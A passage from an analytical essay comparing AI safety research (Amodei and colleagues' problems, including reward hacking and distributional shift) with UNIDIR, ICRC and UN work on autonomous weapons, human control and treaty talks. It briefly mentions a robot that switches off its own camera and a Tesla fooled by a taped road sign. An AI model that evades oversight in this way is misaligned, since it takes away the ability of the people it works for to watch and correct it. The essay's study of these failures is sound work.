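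UNIDIR argued that the five problems would carry over to weapons and gave two examples. The first, a case of distributional shift, was a weapon that is permitted to attack any unidentified moving vehicle and must recognise when an ambulance or a bus full of civilians arrives. The second was an old and possibly untrue story about software that was meant to detect tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. UNIDIR called this reward hacking, but it fits distributional shift better. Amodei and colleagues reserve reward hacking for cases where the objective is wrong and even unlimited data would not help, whereas photographs of tanks in all weathers would have fixed this problem. UNIDIR partly acknowledged this in a footnote. It took the story from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the AI safety field, and Amodei and colleagues cite the same essay.

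Beyond these two examples UNIDIR did not compare the lists. Put side by side, they match only in places.

| Problem for a learning system (Amodei and colleagues) | Nearest causes of failure in UNIDIR's diagram | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Poor design; civilians used as shields | Partly. An objective that covers only the target ignores the people beside it, but here an enemy may have put them there |
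| Reward hacking | Poor design; insufficient testing | Weakly. The tank story is a data problem |
| Scalable oversight | Insufficient testing; automation bias | Partly. One concerns feedback during training, the other people supervising a finished weapon |
| Safe exploration | None close | A weapon that stops learning before deployment does not explore |
| Distributional shift | Surroundings change after launch; civilian objects resemble targets | Closely |
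| None of the five | Jamming, hacking and spoofing; poorly trained users; clashes with other machines | Amodei and colleagues leave attacks on a system to security research |

### One loitering weapon, two vocabularies

Suppose an army launches a loitering weapon in clear weather. Its camera feeds a neural network that has learned to recognise military trucks. Two hours later, it starts to snow.

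An alignment researcher would describe this with two probability distributions, *p₀* for the training images and *p\** for the images over the battlefield. If the correct label *y* for a given image *x* has not changed, so that *p₀(y|x)* = *p\*(y|x)*, engineers can estimate the network's error rate on the battlefield by weighting each training image by *p\*(x)/p₀(x)*. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training images show snow, but half of the battlefield images do. Each snowy training image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.001, or 500. One extra mistake on those ten images would raise the estimated error rate by five percentage points, so the estimate is nearly useless. If the training set contained no snow at all, the method would produce no estimate. To set the weights in advance, the engineers would also have needed to know that it would snow.

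Amodei and colleagues therefore want systems that recognize unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously or ask a person. For the weapon, this could mean holding fire when the images look unfamiliar. They add that there may not be time to ask. On a battlefield, the enemy may also have jammed the radio the weapon would use to ask.

Now suppose the weather stays clear, but a ceasefire begins and the same trucks start carrying refugees. The images look exactly like those in training, and the network labels them as military trucks with high confidence. The right decision about them has changed, so *p₀(y|x)* no longer equals *p\*(y|x)*. Amodei and colleagues warn that assuming this equality is very strong and untestable, and that a system relying on it can fail silently. Their vocabulary can describe the problem, but a check for unfamiliar images will not catch it, because the images do not show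 that a ceasefire has begun.

In UNIDIR's terms, the context for lethal force changed after launch. Investigators would instead start by asking why the weapon was not stopped, since headquarters knew about the ceasefire. Perhaps the commander had ordered radio silence, the operator had misunderstood what the weapon would do if it lost contact, or the unit was using a weapon meant for two-hour flights on a nine-hour one. The remedies would include a limit on flight time or area and a way to recall the weapon, and better image recognition would not replace them. UNIDIR's account is much less useful to an engineer in the snowstorm case, because it offers no way to measure how badly the network will do.

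Amodei and colleagues study a trained model and ask which step of its design or training went wrong, while UNIDIR studies the whole socio-technical system, including the crew, the commander and the enemy. Spazian and colleagues later described autonomous weapons as "systems of systems" whose sensors, controls and interfaces matter as much as their AI. They also repeated a 2018 finding that machines do not become more autonomous by themselves, because people choose to give them more autonomy as they become more intelligent. Alignment researchers would agree that people choose whether to deploy a system, but they also study trained systems that do things nobody chose, like the robot that switches off its own camera.

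Some AI researchers were also dissatisfied with the narrower focus. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pairs three of the problems with a real case each and examines what the original categories leave out.

### Predictability, understandability and known unknowns

UNIDIR returned to the opacity of machine learning with *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) by Arthur Holland Michel. In its announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), the institute called predictability and understandability central to the debate on military AI, but said it was still unclear what either word meant or how anyone would measure and enforce it. The study appeared during a session of the Group of Governmental Experts. According to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, the study's opening chapters explain the two concepts mostly from the perspective of civilian AI,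 so here too the ideas went from AI research to the diplomats.

Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it does it. A system can have one without the other. Anyone can understand how a mine works, but the person who lays it cannot predict who will step on it. A neural network may perform consistently in conditions like those of its tests even though nobody can explain its decisions. A commander needs to anticipate what a weapon will do before launching it, while investigators need to know afterwards why it acted as it did and whether the people responsible could reasonably have foreseen its behaviour.

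Spazian and colleagues add that neither understandability nor predictability is fixed or universally measurable, because both depend on the people involved and the surroundings. An engineer may understand a system that a tired operator does not, and a weapon that is predictable over an empty desert may not be over a town. This makes certification difficult, because a test can show only that a weapon behaved predictably for certain users in certain places, while a treaty on a type of weapon would ideally rest on much broader assurance.

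*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) examines how data problems cause autonomous systems to fail. These systems need data that are complete, accurate, relevant, and similar to the data their makers used in development and testing. In war, they receive incomplete and false data, some of it planted by the enemy. Holland Michel concluded that such systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

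Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video in which an executive of a military sensor company showed off software that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. The article also describes how researchers got a Tesla to accelerate to 85 mph by putting tape on a 35 mph road sign. If testing shows that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers know to watch for that mistake, but they have no reason to suspect an error unlike any found in testing until after the shooting. Holland Michel also worried about errors that spread, as when a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that an area is almost free of civilians and soldiers act on the report without time to check it.

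"Impossible to anticipate" is true of a particular failure, but less so of failures in general. Engineers can predict how many light bulbs will burn out each year without knowing which ones. Their prediction depends on next year's conditions resembling last year's, and in war the enemy works to prevent that. So Holland Michel's claim is strongest for weapons that face a capable opponent in unfamiliar places, and considerably weaker for a ship's gun that shoots at missiles over open sea.

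This makes legal responsibility hard to assign. It may be unfair to blame a commander for a specific technical fault that nobody could have foreseen. But everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail, so the commander might still count as having foreseen some harm. Spazian and colleagues call this a paradox and leave it unresolved. Amodei and colleagues, drawing on older statistical work, had described most of the underlying data problem five years before *Known Unknowns*, but had not asked who would be responsible for its consequences in a war.

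### Later work, and who cites whom

UNIDIR then followed up on several causes from its 2016 diagram. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022) examined how the design of controls affects human control. The institute also widened its scope, introducing a study of AI "beyond weapons" in a list of its publications and noting there that the UN had so far discussed military AI mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts (UNIDIR 2023). In July 2025 it published *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, a road map for governments that covers the military use of AI as a whole.

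The comparison with self-driving cars returned in February 2026, in a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorted crashes in San Francisco into missed detections, possible false detections, planning mistakes, and unexpected actions by others. The first two are failures of perception. In 2016 UNIDIR had cited an earlier Cummings paper on automation bias, but for the cars themselves it could cite only the distance Google's had driven. By 2026 there were reported crashes to classify, because American regulators require companies to report them. Armed forces publish nothing comparable about their weapons, so UNIDIR's map of causes still doesn't show how often each one occurs.

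UNIDIR's accident paper quotes Amodei and colleagues, so its researchers had read at least some AI safety work. There is much less sign of alignment researchers reading UNIDIR. The 2016 alignment paper came out before the accident paper, but it could have cited UNIDIR's earlier papers. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) lists *The Black Box, Unlocked* in its bibliography, but it is about building military AI. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) comes closest to joining the two literatures, though it applies machine-learning safety ideas to weapons loosely. It uses "grokking" for weapons that adapt in unforeseen ways, whereas machine-learning researchers use the word for a network that suddenly begins to generalise late in training.

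Perrow's theory did reach the AI safety field by another route. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) combines normal accident theory and high reliability theory, which UNIDIR had discussed together, with the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper describes AI safety as a field focused on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. Proving that alignment researchers ignored UNIDIR would require searching the reference lists of the alignment literature since 2016, rather than relying on a handful of papers.

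## The Red Cross: human control and the laws of war

UNIDIR treated unpredictable weapons as a safety problem, while the ICRC approached them through the laws of war. Those laws place duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and these people cannot meet their duties without a fair idea of what their weapons will hit.

The ICRC held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2014, shortly before the CCW's experts began to meet. The second, in Versoix, near Geneva, in March 2016, brought together 14 specialists in robotics, law, policy and ethics and representatives of 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report of that meeting, explains why the organisation defines these weapons by their critical functions. All three speakers in the opening session agreed that no clear line separates an "automated"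 weapon from an "autonomous" one. The ICRC therefore based its definition only on the tasks humans no longer performed, regardless of how sophisticated the machine was.

Some participants thought this definition was too broad for a treaty because it includes weapons that armies had used for years without legal trouble. The ICRC wanted those weapons included because the restrictions armies already placed on them could show where limits belonged. One speaker objected that selecting and attacking are only two steps in a longer targeting process, and that people could give up the decision to kill by handing over too many of the other steps to machines. Today's dispute over decision-support systems is about those other steps.

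Another speaker described a ground robot with strict limits on what it could attack but complete freedom over its route. The robot might harm civilians by driving through a village on the way. Three months later, the standard alignment paper, by Amodei and colleagues, used the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to describe the same kind of failure, a negative side effect. The military example came first, but it was a single remark, and the ICRC published it only in August 2016, after the paper.

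The ICRC also consulted AI and robotics experts at a round table in June 2018. The ICRC (2019) then told the Group of Governmental Experts that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already required human supervision, a way to switch the machine off, and limits on where it could operate.

### What the law asks of a commander

The ICRC gave its fullest legal argument in an October 2025 position paper, which it reissued with small changes that December. The ICRC argues that because the law binds commanders, not machines, software can do only technical work, such as matching a radar signal to a profile. A person must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the software's work is good enough to rely on.

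Distinction depends first on what counts as a military objective. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. A hill, a hotel where troops are sleeping or a bridge the enemy is about to cross can become one through its location, use or purpose. Such an object is a lawful target only while it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, so the hotel stops being a lawful target once the troops leave.

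People's status can change even faster. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the act lasts, though both thefts would look the same on camera. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or helpless from wounds, but states have never agreed on one sign of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

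To judge proportionality, commanders must forecast civilian harm, including indirect harm such as the effects of damaging a city's infrastructure. They must weigh that harm against military advantage, although the two have no common unit and both change with time and place. The duty of precaution continues during the attack, so instructions issued beforehand are not enough. Commanders must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

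All these duties concern a particular attack, so it matters when an attack begins. Some lawyers think it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which human judgment is assured. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) take the same view in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC. They reason that from activation onwards the weapon endangers everyone in the area who fits its target profile, whether or not its sensors have detected them. In a 1982 survey, military lawyers had reasoned similarly about mines.

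This puts a heavy burden on whoever activates the weapon. A commander who orders a strike on one truck can first find out who is using it, but one who sends a weapon to look for trucks of that model along a road for two hours must account for every such truck that might pass, including any carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC contrasts this with a weapon that detects the sound of one class of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is much less likely to trigger.

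Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three difficulties here. The "numbers" challenge is that sensors supply measurements, while the law requires value judgments. The "context" challenge is that the facts behind a judgment may change between activation and strike. The "predictability" challenge is that even a weapon with simple, fixed rules has uncertain effects, because its surroundings determine when it fires. If the weapon keeps learning after launch, its rules are uncertain too. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate to firing blind, which the law already forbids as indiscriminate.

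The ICRC wants commanders to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful. No one could literally guarantee that, even for an ordinary missile, because missiles can miss. Elsewhere the ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" and limits the duty to foreseeable changes. It does not put a number on the acceptable risk, which is consistent with its view that legal judgment cannot be reduced to a formula. A safety engineer who follows Khlaaf's approach would still want to know how often the weapon is allowed to hit the wrong target.

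### Article 36 and "meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine had been less firm. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the control system properly assessed distinction and proportionality. The ministry expected AI capable of this in less than 15 years.

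In April 2013, Article 36's *Killer Robots* drew attention to the conflict. Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. The group asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Those planning an attack would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person would have to start the attack through a positive action, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome. Control would no longer be meaningful if one weapon carried out several attacks that each needed separate consideration.

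The ministry had treated proportionality as a problem that was hard for a machine to solve. Article 36 replied that the problem has no solution, because the law does not fix the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. A person therefore has to make a moral choice and answer for it. On this view, better software would not help and the ministry's 15-year forecast is irrelevant.

Article 36 put its question to the treaty's delegates that November in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). Meaningful human control became a major theme of the expert talks in May 2014. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks. But people often left out the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR noted in 2014 that speakers could mean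 control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A weapon with an off switch might meet the loosest of these definitions but not the strictest. *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014), a summary by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes UNIDIR's conclusion that the idea offered "an approach to the discussion" but not a solution to the questions themselves.

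Horowitz and Scharre (2015), two researchers linked to the same think tank, were harsher. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, they warned that without a definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude" that only seemed to settle the matter. They also argued that any standard should fit existing practice, in which a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers yet has meaningful control. Their version requires informed and conscious decisions about using weapons, enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and proper testing and training. It is less specific than Article 36's about each separate attack, so it leaves more room for a weapon that chooses among targets.

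Supporters saw some merit in the phrase's vagueness. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) praised its "constructive ambiguity", which let diplomats talk without first agreeing on what autonomy is, but conceded that someone still had to fill in the content. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) had already acknowledged that people were using the phrase in different ways.

### Turning control into limits

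SIPRI and the ICRC tried to define what human control requires. Participants at their June 2019 workshop in Stockholm worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that a user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where it will operate, and must exercise judgment and intent in the specific attack. They proposed three kinds of control to make this possible.

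Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, range, operating time and munitions, and can make it shut down when it exceeds those limits. Controls on the surroundings keep civilians out of the area, for instance with exclusion zones at sea or barriers and warnings on land. Supervision lets a person watch the weapon, veto a strike or deactivate it.

The right mix depends on the circumstances. If the enemy can jam the radio link, supervision may fail, so the limits on the weapon must be tighter. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to consider each one, so the weapon needs strict limits on its targets and surroundings instead. In a town, nobody can reliably keep civilians away, so somebody has to watch the weapon throughout. When the targets are people, whose status can change from moment to moment, Boulanin and colleagues thought that live human control of some kind would probably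 always be necessary. They also acknowledged that people supervise machines badly over long periods, which limits how much an army can rely on supervision.

The framework partly addresses the charge of vagueness, because an army can use it to work out what to adjust and a treaty could turn the limits into rules. But people could still disagree about what "reasonable certainty" means.

The workshop's participants included the roboticists Raja Chatila and Ludovic Righetti but nobody known mainly for technical alignment research. However, Boulanin and colleagues cite two open letters on autonomous weapons from the Future of Life Institute, so they knew that at least one AI safety organisation was interested in the subject.

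### The 2021 position

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits, and on 12 May 2021 it asked for new legally binding rules. Its president, Peter Maurer, presented the change to diplomats in a virtual briefing, published as *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*.

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons are indiscriminate. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, both on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, with limits on their targets, duration, area and number of strikes, and on the situations in which armies use them. A person would have to be able to supervise them and step in.

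Boulanin and colleagues set out the ethical case in 2020. A weapon that fires when sensor data match a profile treats a human being as a set of data points and removes the chance of mercy, since a soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully shoot. They noted that this reasoning, applied strictly, would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon that endangers people. The ICRC does not go that far. Its proposal would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside. The legal grounds explain this distinction between tanks and soldiers better than the ethical ones, because a tank normally remains a military objective while an individual soldier's status can change in seconds, although a tank's crew can surrender too.

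Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed the ICRC's position as a significant development, for both its structure and its call for new law. Paul Scharre, in Defense One (2021), called the position nuanced and predicted that the debate would turn to what counts as an "unpredictable" weapon. That question is difficult because, as UNIDIR had shown, a neural network can be predictable without being understandable. The ICRC's formula requires understanding, prediction and explanation together, so it could forbid such a network even if the network stopped learning before deployment.

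The 2025 paper leaves the scope unclear. In some passages the ICRC is mainly concerned with software that changes after activation, but in another it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. Its position on targets and locations did become clearer. In 2021 the ICRC gave restricting attacks to military objectives by nature and to areas without civilians as examples of possible limits. In 2025 it asked for both restrictions.

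### An air-defence gun and a small drone

Two systems described at the 2016 meeting illustrate how these rules apply. The Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) protects military bases from incoming fire. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates where the system may fire. A commander switches it on for limited periods and can stop it. The Hero 30 is a loitering weapon for use against people, with a range of 40 km, a flight time of 30 minutes and a half-kilogram warhead. In 2016 a human operator chose its targets, so it fell outside the ICRC's definition. The speaker on loitering weapons named it as a type that could become autonomous, and the last column of the table covers a hypothetical autonomous version.

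| The ICRC's rule | C-RAM | Hero 30, if its software chose the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Users can understand, predict and explain its effects | Probably satisfied, since the task is narrow | Doubtful, especially with machine learning |
| It does not target people | Satisfied | Broken |
| It attacks only military objectives by nature | Satisfied, since it shoots at rockets and shells | Broken |
| It has limits on time and area | Satisfied | Short flight, but a wide area |
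| No civilians are present | Depends on what surrounds the base | Hard to ensure within 40 km |
| A person can supervise and stop it | Satisfied on paper | Depends on the radio link |

Participants at the meeting asked whether a person had time to intervene, given the C-RAM's speed. The speaker on the system answered that it ran for limited periods and that there had been no reported incident of civilian harm in 11 years. Another speaker said that Israel's Iron Dome, a similar system, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. The C-RAM's safety depends largely on its narrow task and the flight data its crew supplies, and much less on anyone watching each shot. A strict rule against using such weapons near civilians could cause trouble for a base inside a city, where the gun might also be protecting those civilians.

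The ICRC would ban the autonomous Hero 30 even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and even if the army sent it only over an empty battlefield.

### Whether existing law is enough

The British government held in 2013 that existing humanitarian law was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons", and declined to seek a ban. The US government has likewise pressed for compliance with existing law. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain that calls for an extra rule if a future weapon can satisfy distinction and proportionality. People who hold this view may still value human control, but as a way to help armies obey the law.

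Boulanin and colleagues describe a more optimistic school, citing the legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. Its members think that only technology limits autonomy, and that users will need to control weapons less during an attack as the weapons improve. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting suggested that a machine might sometimes do better than a soldier. In the 2004 battle of Fallujah, American marines had a split second to tell civilians from fighters, but a machine could wait longer for evidence before firing.

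This is a good reason not to put a frightened soldier in the doorway, but a remotely controlled robot could wait too. It supports autonomy only if the robot has lost its radio link or its software judges the evidence better than a distant operator would. Current AI models can handle context far better than the target profiles the ICRC has in mind, which weakens its claim that only humans can reliably interpret a gesture of surrender. The ICRC's claim that a person must make the judgment and answer for it does not depend on how well the machine performs.

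The law on precautions could support or oppose the use of autonomous weapons. The ICRC argues that commanders may have to choose another weapon if an autonomous one would prevent them from giving a warning or cancelling an attack at the last minute. But if tests showed that an autonomous weapon spared more civilians than any alternative, the duty to minimise harm would favour using it. Neither side has published comparative accident rates that would settle the question.

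Advocates also argue that new rules are needed for accountability, because if software picks the wrong target, perhaps nobody has committed a crime. A lawyer at the 2016 meeting argued that this accountability gap was narrower than it seemed. Under the International Criminal Court's standard, a prosecutor would have to show that the operator meant the weapon to hit civilians or knew that it would. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and customary criminal law, knowingly accepting the risk would be enough.

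The ICRC agrees that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons severely. It still wants a treaty because, it says, states disagree about what the law requires and their private reviews of new weapons cannot resolve this. The advocacy group Article 36 had told the British government that if it thought the law already prohibited fully autonomous attacks, it should say so and support a treaty to that effect, and that if it thought the law allowed them, a treaty was needed even more.

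The ICRC also points to precedent. States restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and the following year most of them agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. They banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them, which the ICRC regards as a better model because no one had to give up a weapon already in service. It wants autonomous weapons that target people banned before they exist too, although anti-personnel mines already meet its definition of such weapons, and it concedes that some military powers have refused to give them up.

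### The gap around decision support

The ICRC's 2025 paper does not cover decision-support systems and refers readers to a separate submission on military AI that the ICRC made to the UN Secretary-General that year. Much of the paper's legal argument still applies to these systems. If a person must determine whether a target is lawful and whether the machine's work is reliable enough, an officer who approves a name without knowing how the software chose it has not determined either.

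Boulanin and colleagues identified this problem in 2020, almost four years before Abraham's report on Lavender. Some systems give an operator a list of targets to choose from, and others pick one target for the operator to approve. If the operator rubber-stamps the result, they wrote, either kind could in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remotely controlled one. They added that the ethical objection to treating people as data might extend to ordinary weapons, if armies relied too heavily on something like a phone signal when deciding whom to attack.

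The ICRC's proposed treaty would not cover such cases. It would bar an army from letting the Hero 30 choose people to attack, but would allow it to install the same recognition software and have an operator confirm each person with a tap on a screen. In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General called on states to finish negotiating rules on autonomous weapons by 2026.

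## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the United Nations talks

In 2013, a coalition of advocacy groups launched a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, eight years before the Red Cross first asked for one. The groups had agreed at a meeting in New York in October 2012 to work together. A month later, Human Rights Watch, one of the members, published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. *Losing Humanity* called on governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty, and cited predictions that armies could have them within 20 to 30 years. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 two days later.

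Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even if a person supervised it, when the supervision was so limited that the machine was effectively on its own. It also considered two ways to make such weapons comply with the laws of war, and doubted that either would work. One was an "ethical governor", proposed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, which would check every planned attack against the rules and block the unlawful ones. The other was "strong AI", meaning software that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

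The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London in April 2013. Several of its founders had worked on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, which both ended in treaties banning the weapons, so a ban was the model they knew. The founding members also included Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which academics had set up in 2009.

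Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, gave the UN a similar warning that spring. He was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His predecessor, Philip Alston, had raised the subject in 2010. Heyns asked states to stop testing, producing and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on an international framework. Such a moratorium is easier to accept than a ban because it leaves the final decision open. Heyns also acknowledged that machines might save lives, since they do not kill out of panic or revenge. Almost two dozen states spoke when the council debated his report in May 2013.

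### The case for a ban, and the replies to it

Human Rights Watch's legal argument was that software could not tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian deaths against military gain. In a 2013 reply, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt accused Human Rights Watch of confusing a weapon that is unlawful in itself with one that somebody could use unlawfully. A machine that cannot recognise a civilian is no threat to civilians in a tank battle in an empty desert, and the law already forbids sending it into a town. This is a good answer to a total ban, but not to the limits the Red Cross later proposed on where armies may use such weapons. Human Rights Watch's argument also gets weaker as software improves, and software has improved greatly since 2012.

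Human Rights Watch also raised the accountability gap, since the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander could each say they had not intended a death the weapon caused. But states can assign responsibility in advance, for instance by holding whoever activates the weapon responsible for everything it hits. On that view, the gap justifies a rule about responsibility but not a ban on the weapon. Campaigners can reply that a commander blamed for something nobody could foresee is a scapegoat, which was also UNIDIR's worry.

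The moral argument for a ban depends least on technology. Its premise is that a machine should not decide that a person will die, however accurate it is. One objection is that an artillery shell cannot consider its victim either, and that if machines killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths. Supporters of a ban can answer that a person chose where to fire the shell, whereas an autonomous weapon leaves the choice of victim to software. Whether that difference justifies additional deaths is a question of values that accident statistics would not settle.

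Campaigners also pointed out that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, while a dictator's robots would never refuse. However, soldiers have carried out most of history's massacres, and robots do not loot or rape. A related argument is that leaders start wars more readily when their own soldiers are safe. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman objected that this applies to any technology that protects soldiers, including remotely piloted drones.

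Finally, the campaign wanted to act before armies came to depend on the weapons. Costa Rica told diplomats in 2016 that states should prohibit them "before they are built", as they had done with blinding lasers. But a blinding laser is one kind of device with a narrow purpose, and armies gave up little by renouncing it. Armies add autonomy in small steps, often through new software for a weapon that a person already steers. Anderson and Waxman argued in 2013 that this gradual development would defeat a ban. An inspector looking at Israel's Harop, which can attack with or without an operator, could not tell which mode its owner planned to use. The campaign has never convincingly answered this verification problem, which is the best argument against the treaty it originally proposed.

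### How one state can stop the others

In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to take up lethal autonomous weapons. This moved the main discussion from the Human Rights Council, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, to a body that decides by consensus.

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, each on a type of weapon or danger, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that accepted it, and Russia, for example, could decline it.

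Consensus, however, means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. A single objection can stop a meeting from adopting its agenda, prevent the Group of Governmental Experts from getting a mandate or issuing a report, or block the start of negotiations. Any one of the 128 parties can therefore stop the others from negotiating rules within the CCW, even though it would be free to reject those rules.

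Supporters of this arrangement value it because the main military powers are all members, and rules that those powers accept are worth more than rules that only unarmed states sign. But in 1996 the convention's members adopted weak rules on landmines, so Canada started separate talks that led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. After the members failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started separate talks that led to a ban in 2008. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) includes a Guardian report that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The convention's members did agree on a protocol in 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

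### From informal meetings to a draft text

The CCW held week-long informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, described the last one in detail in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016). She counted 40 campaigners and 94 states at the meeting, up from 87 states in 2014. By then 67 states had set out a position in an international forum, 44 of them in 2013.

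Fourteen states, beginning with Pakistan, supported a pre-emptive ban, and none of them was among the largest arms producers. The United States said autonomy might make attacks more precise and reduce civilian casualties, and Israel saw possible humanitarian advantages. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey thought existing law was enough. The Netherlands supported neither a moratorium nor the deployment of weapons without meaningful human control. China and Russia mostly commented on what others had said.

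The participants, including Israel, the United States and Russia, generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. But SIPRI's survey a year later included 49 systems that could attack on their own, so the governments were evidently reserving the term for something more advanced. This made the subject easier to discuss, because no state had to defend a weapon it owned, but also meant that a ban might not cover any weapon in service.

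They disagreed about the human role as well. The German chairman, Michael Biontino, got everyone to accept "appropriate human involvement", a compromise between the campaigners' standard and the American one. Wareham called the phrase awkward. She also warned against a "long, drawn-out process that achieves a weak or no result", and suggested that states could take the subject to another forum if that happened.

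In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which made the talks formal. The group first met in November 2017. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Another review conference, in December 2021, extended the group's work but did not start negotiations. The group met for two weeks in 2022.

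In 2023 the members gave the group its first three-year mandate, asking it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts draft the possible contents of a treaty without committing to one. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. The version dated 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. After twelve years of talks, this description was close to the Pentagon's 2012 wording. It was still provisional, because no part of the text counted as agreed until all of it was.

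In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states took that position, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project. Formal diplomacy moved more slowly. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 skipped its general debate, set the dates for 2026 and closed after 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

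### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so states that were tired of vetoes took the subject there as well. Its resolutions aren't binding, but the votes show how many governments support them. The Assembly's First Committee votes on disarmament resolutions, usually in late October or early November, and then the full Assembly votes on them.

| Year | First vote: for, against, abstaining | What the Assembly asked for |
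|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Consultations in New York, held in May 2025 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | Completion of the Geneva draft, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Negotiations on autonomous weapons |

The second votes were 152 to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The totals changed little, although the requests grew steadily from a report to negotiations. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. Russia voted against all three.

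States can vote for a resolution without supporting a ban or even binding rules. Many of the 163 states that wanted negotiations in October 2026 had not asked for a binding treaty, and some of them resisted one in Geneva three weeks later.

### The Seventh Review Conference

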